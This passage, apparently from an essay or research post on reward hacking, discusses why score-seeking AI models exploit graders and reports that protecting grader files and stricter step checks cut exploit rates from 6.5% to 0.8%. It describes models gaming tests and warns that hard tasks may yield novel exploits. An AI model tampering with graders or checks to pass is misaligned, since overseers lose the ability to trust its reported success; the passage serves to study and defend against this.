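Byrnes's contrast also concerns why models misbehave, while the premise about unintended strategies concerns the methods they use. So far, the more score-seeking models have mostly used familiar methods, probably because those were available and worked. Familiar methods can do serious harm, as human fraud and sabotage do, but they are also the ones developers know how to block. Thaman reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% by protecting the grader's files and checking each step more strictly, with almost no effect on how often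 models completed their tasks. If developers train models against such hardened checks, honest work will usually be the easiest way left to earn the reward. But on tasks where honest work almost never succeeds, the attempts that still pass will increasingly use methods nobody thought to block.
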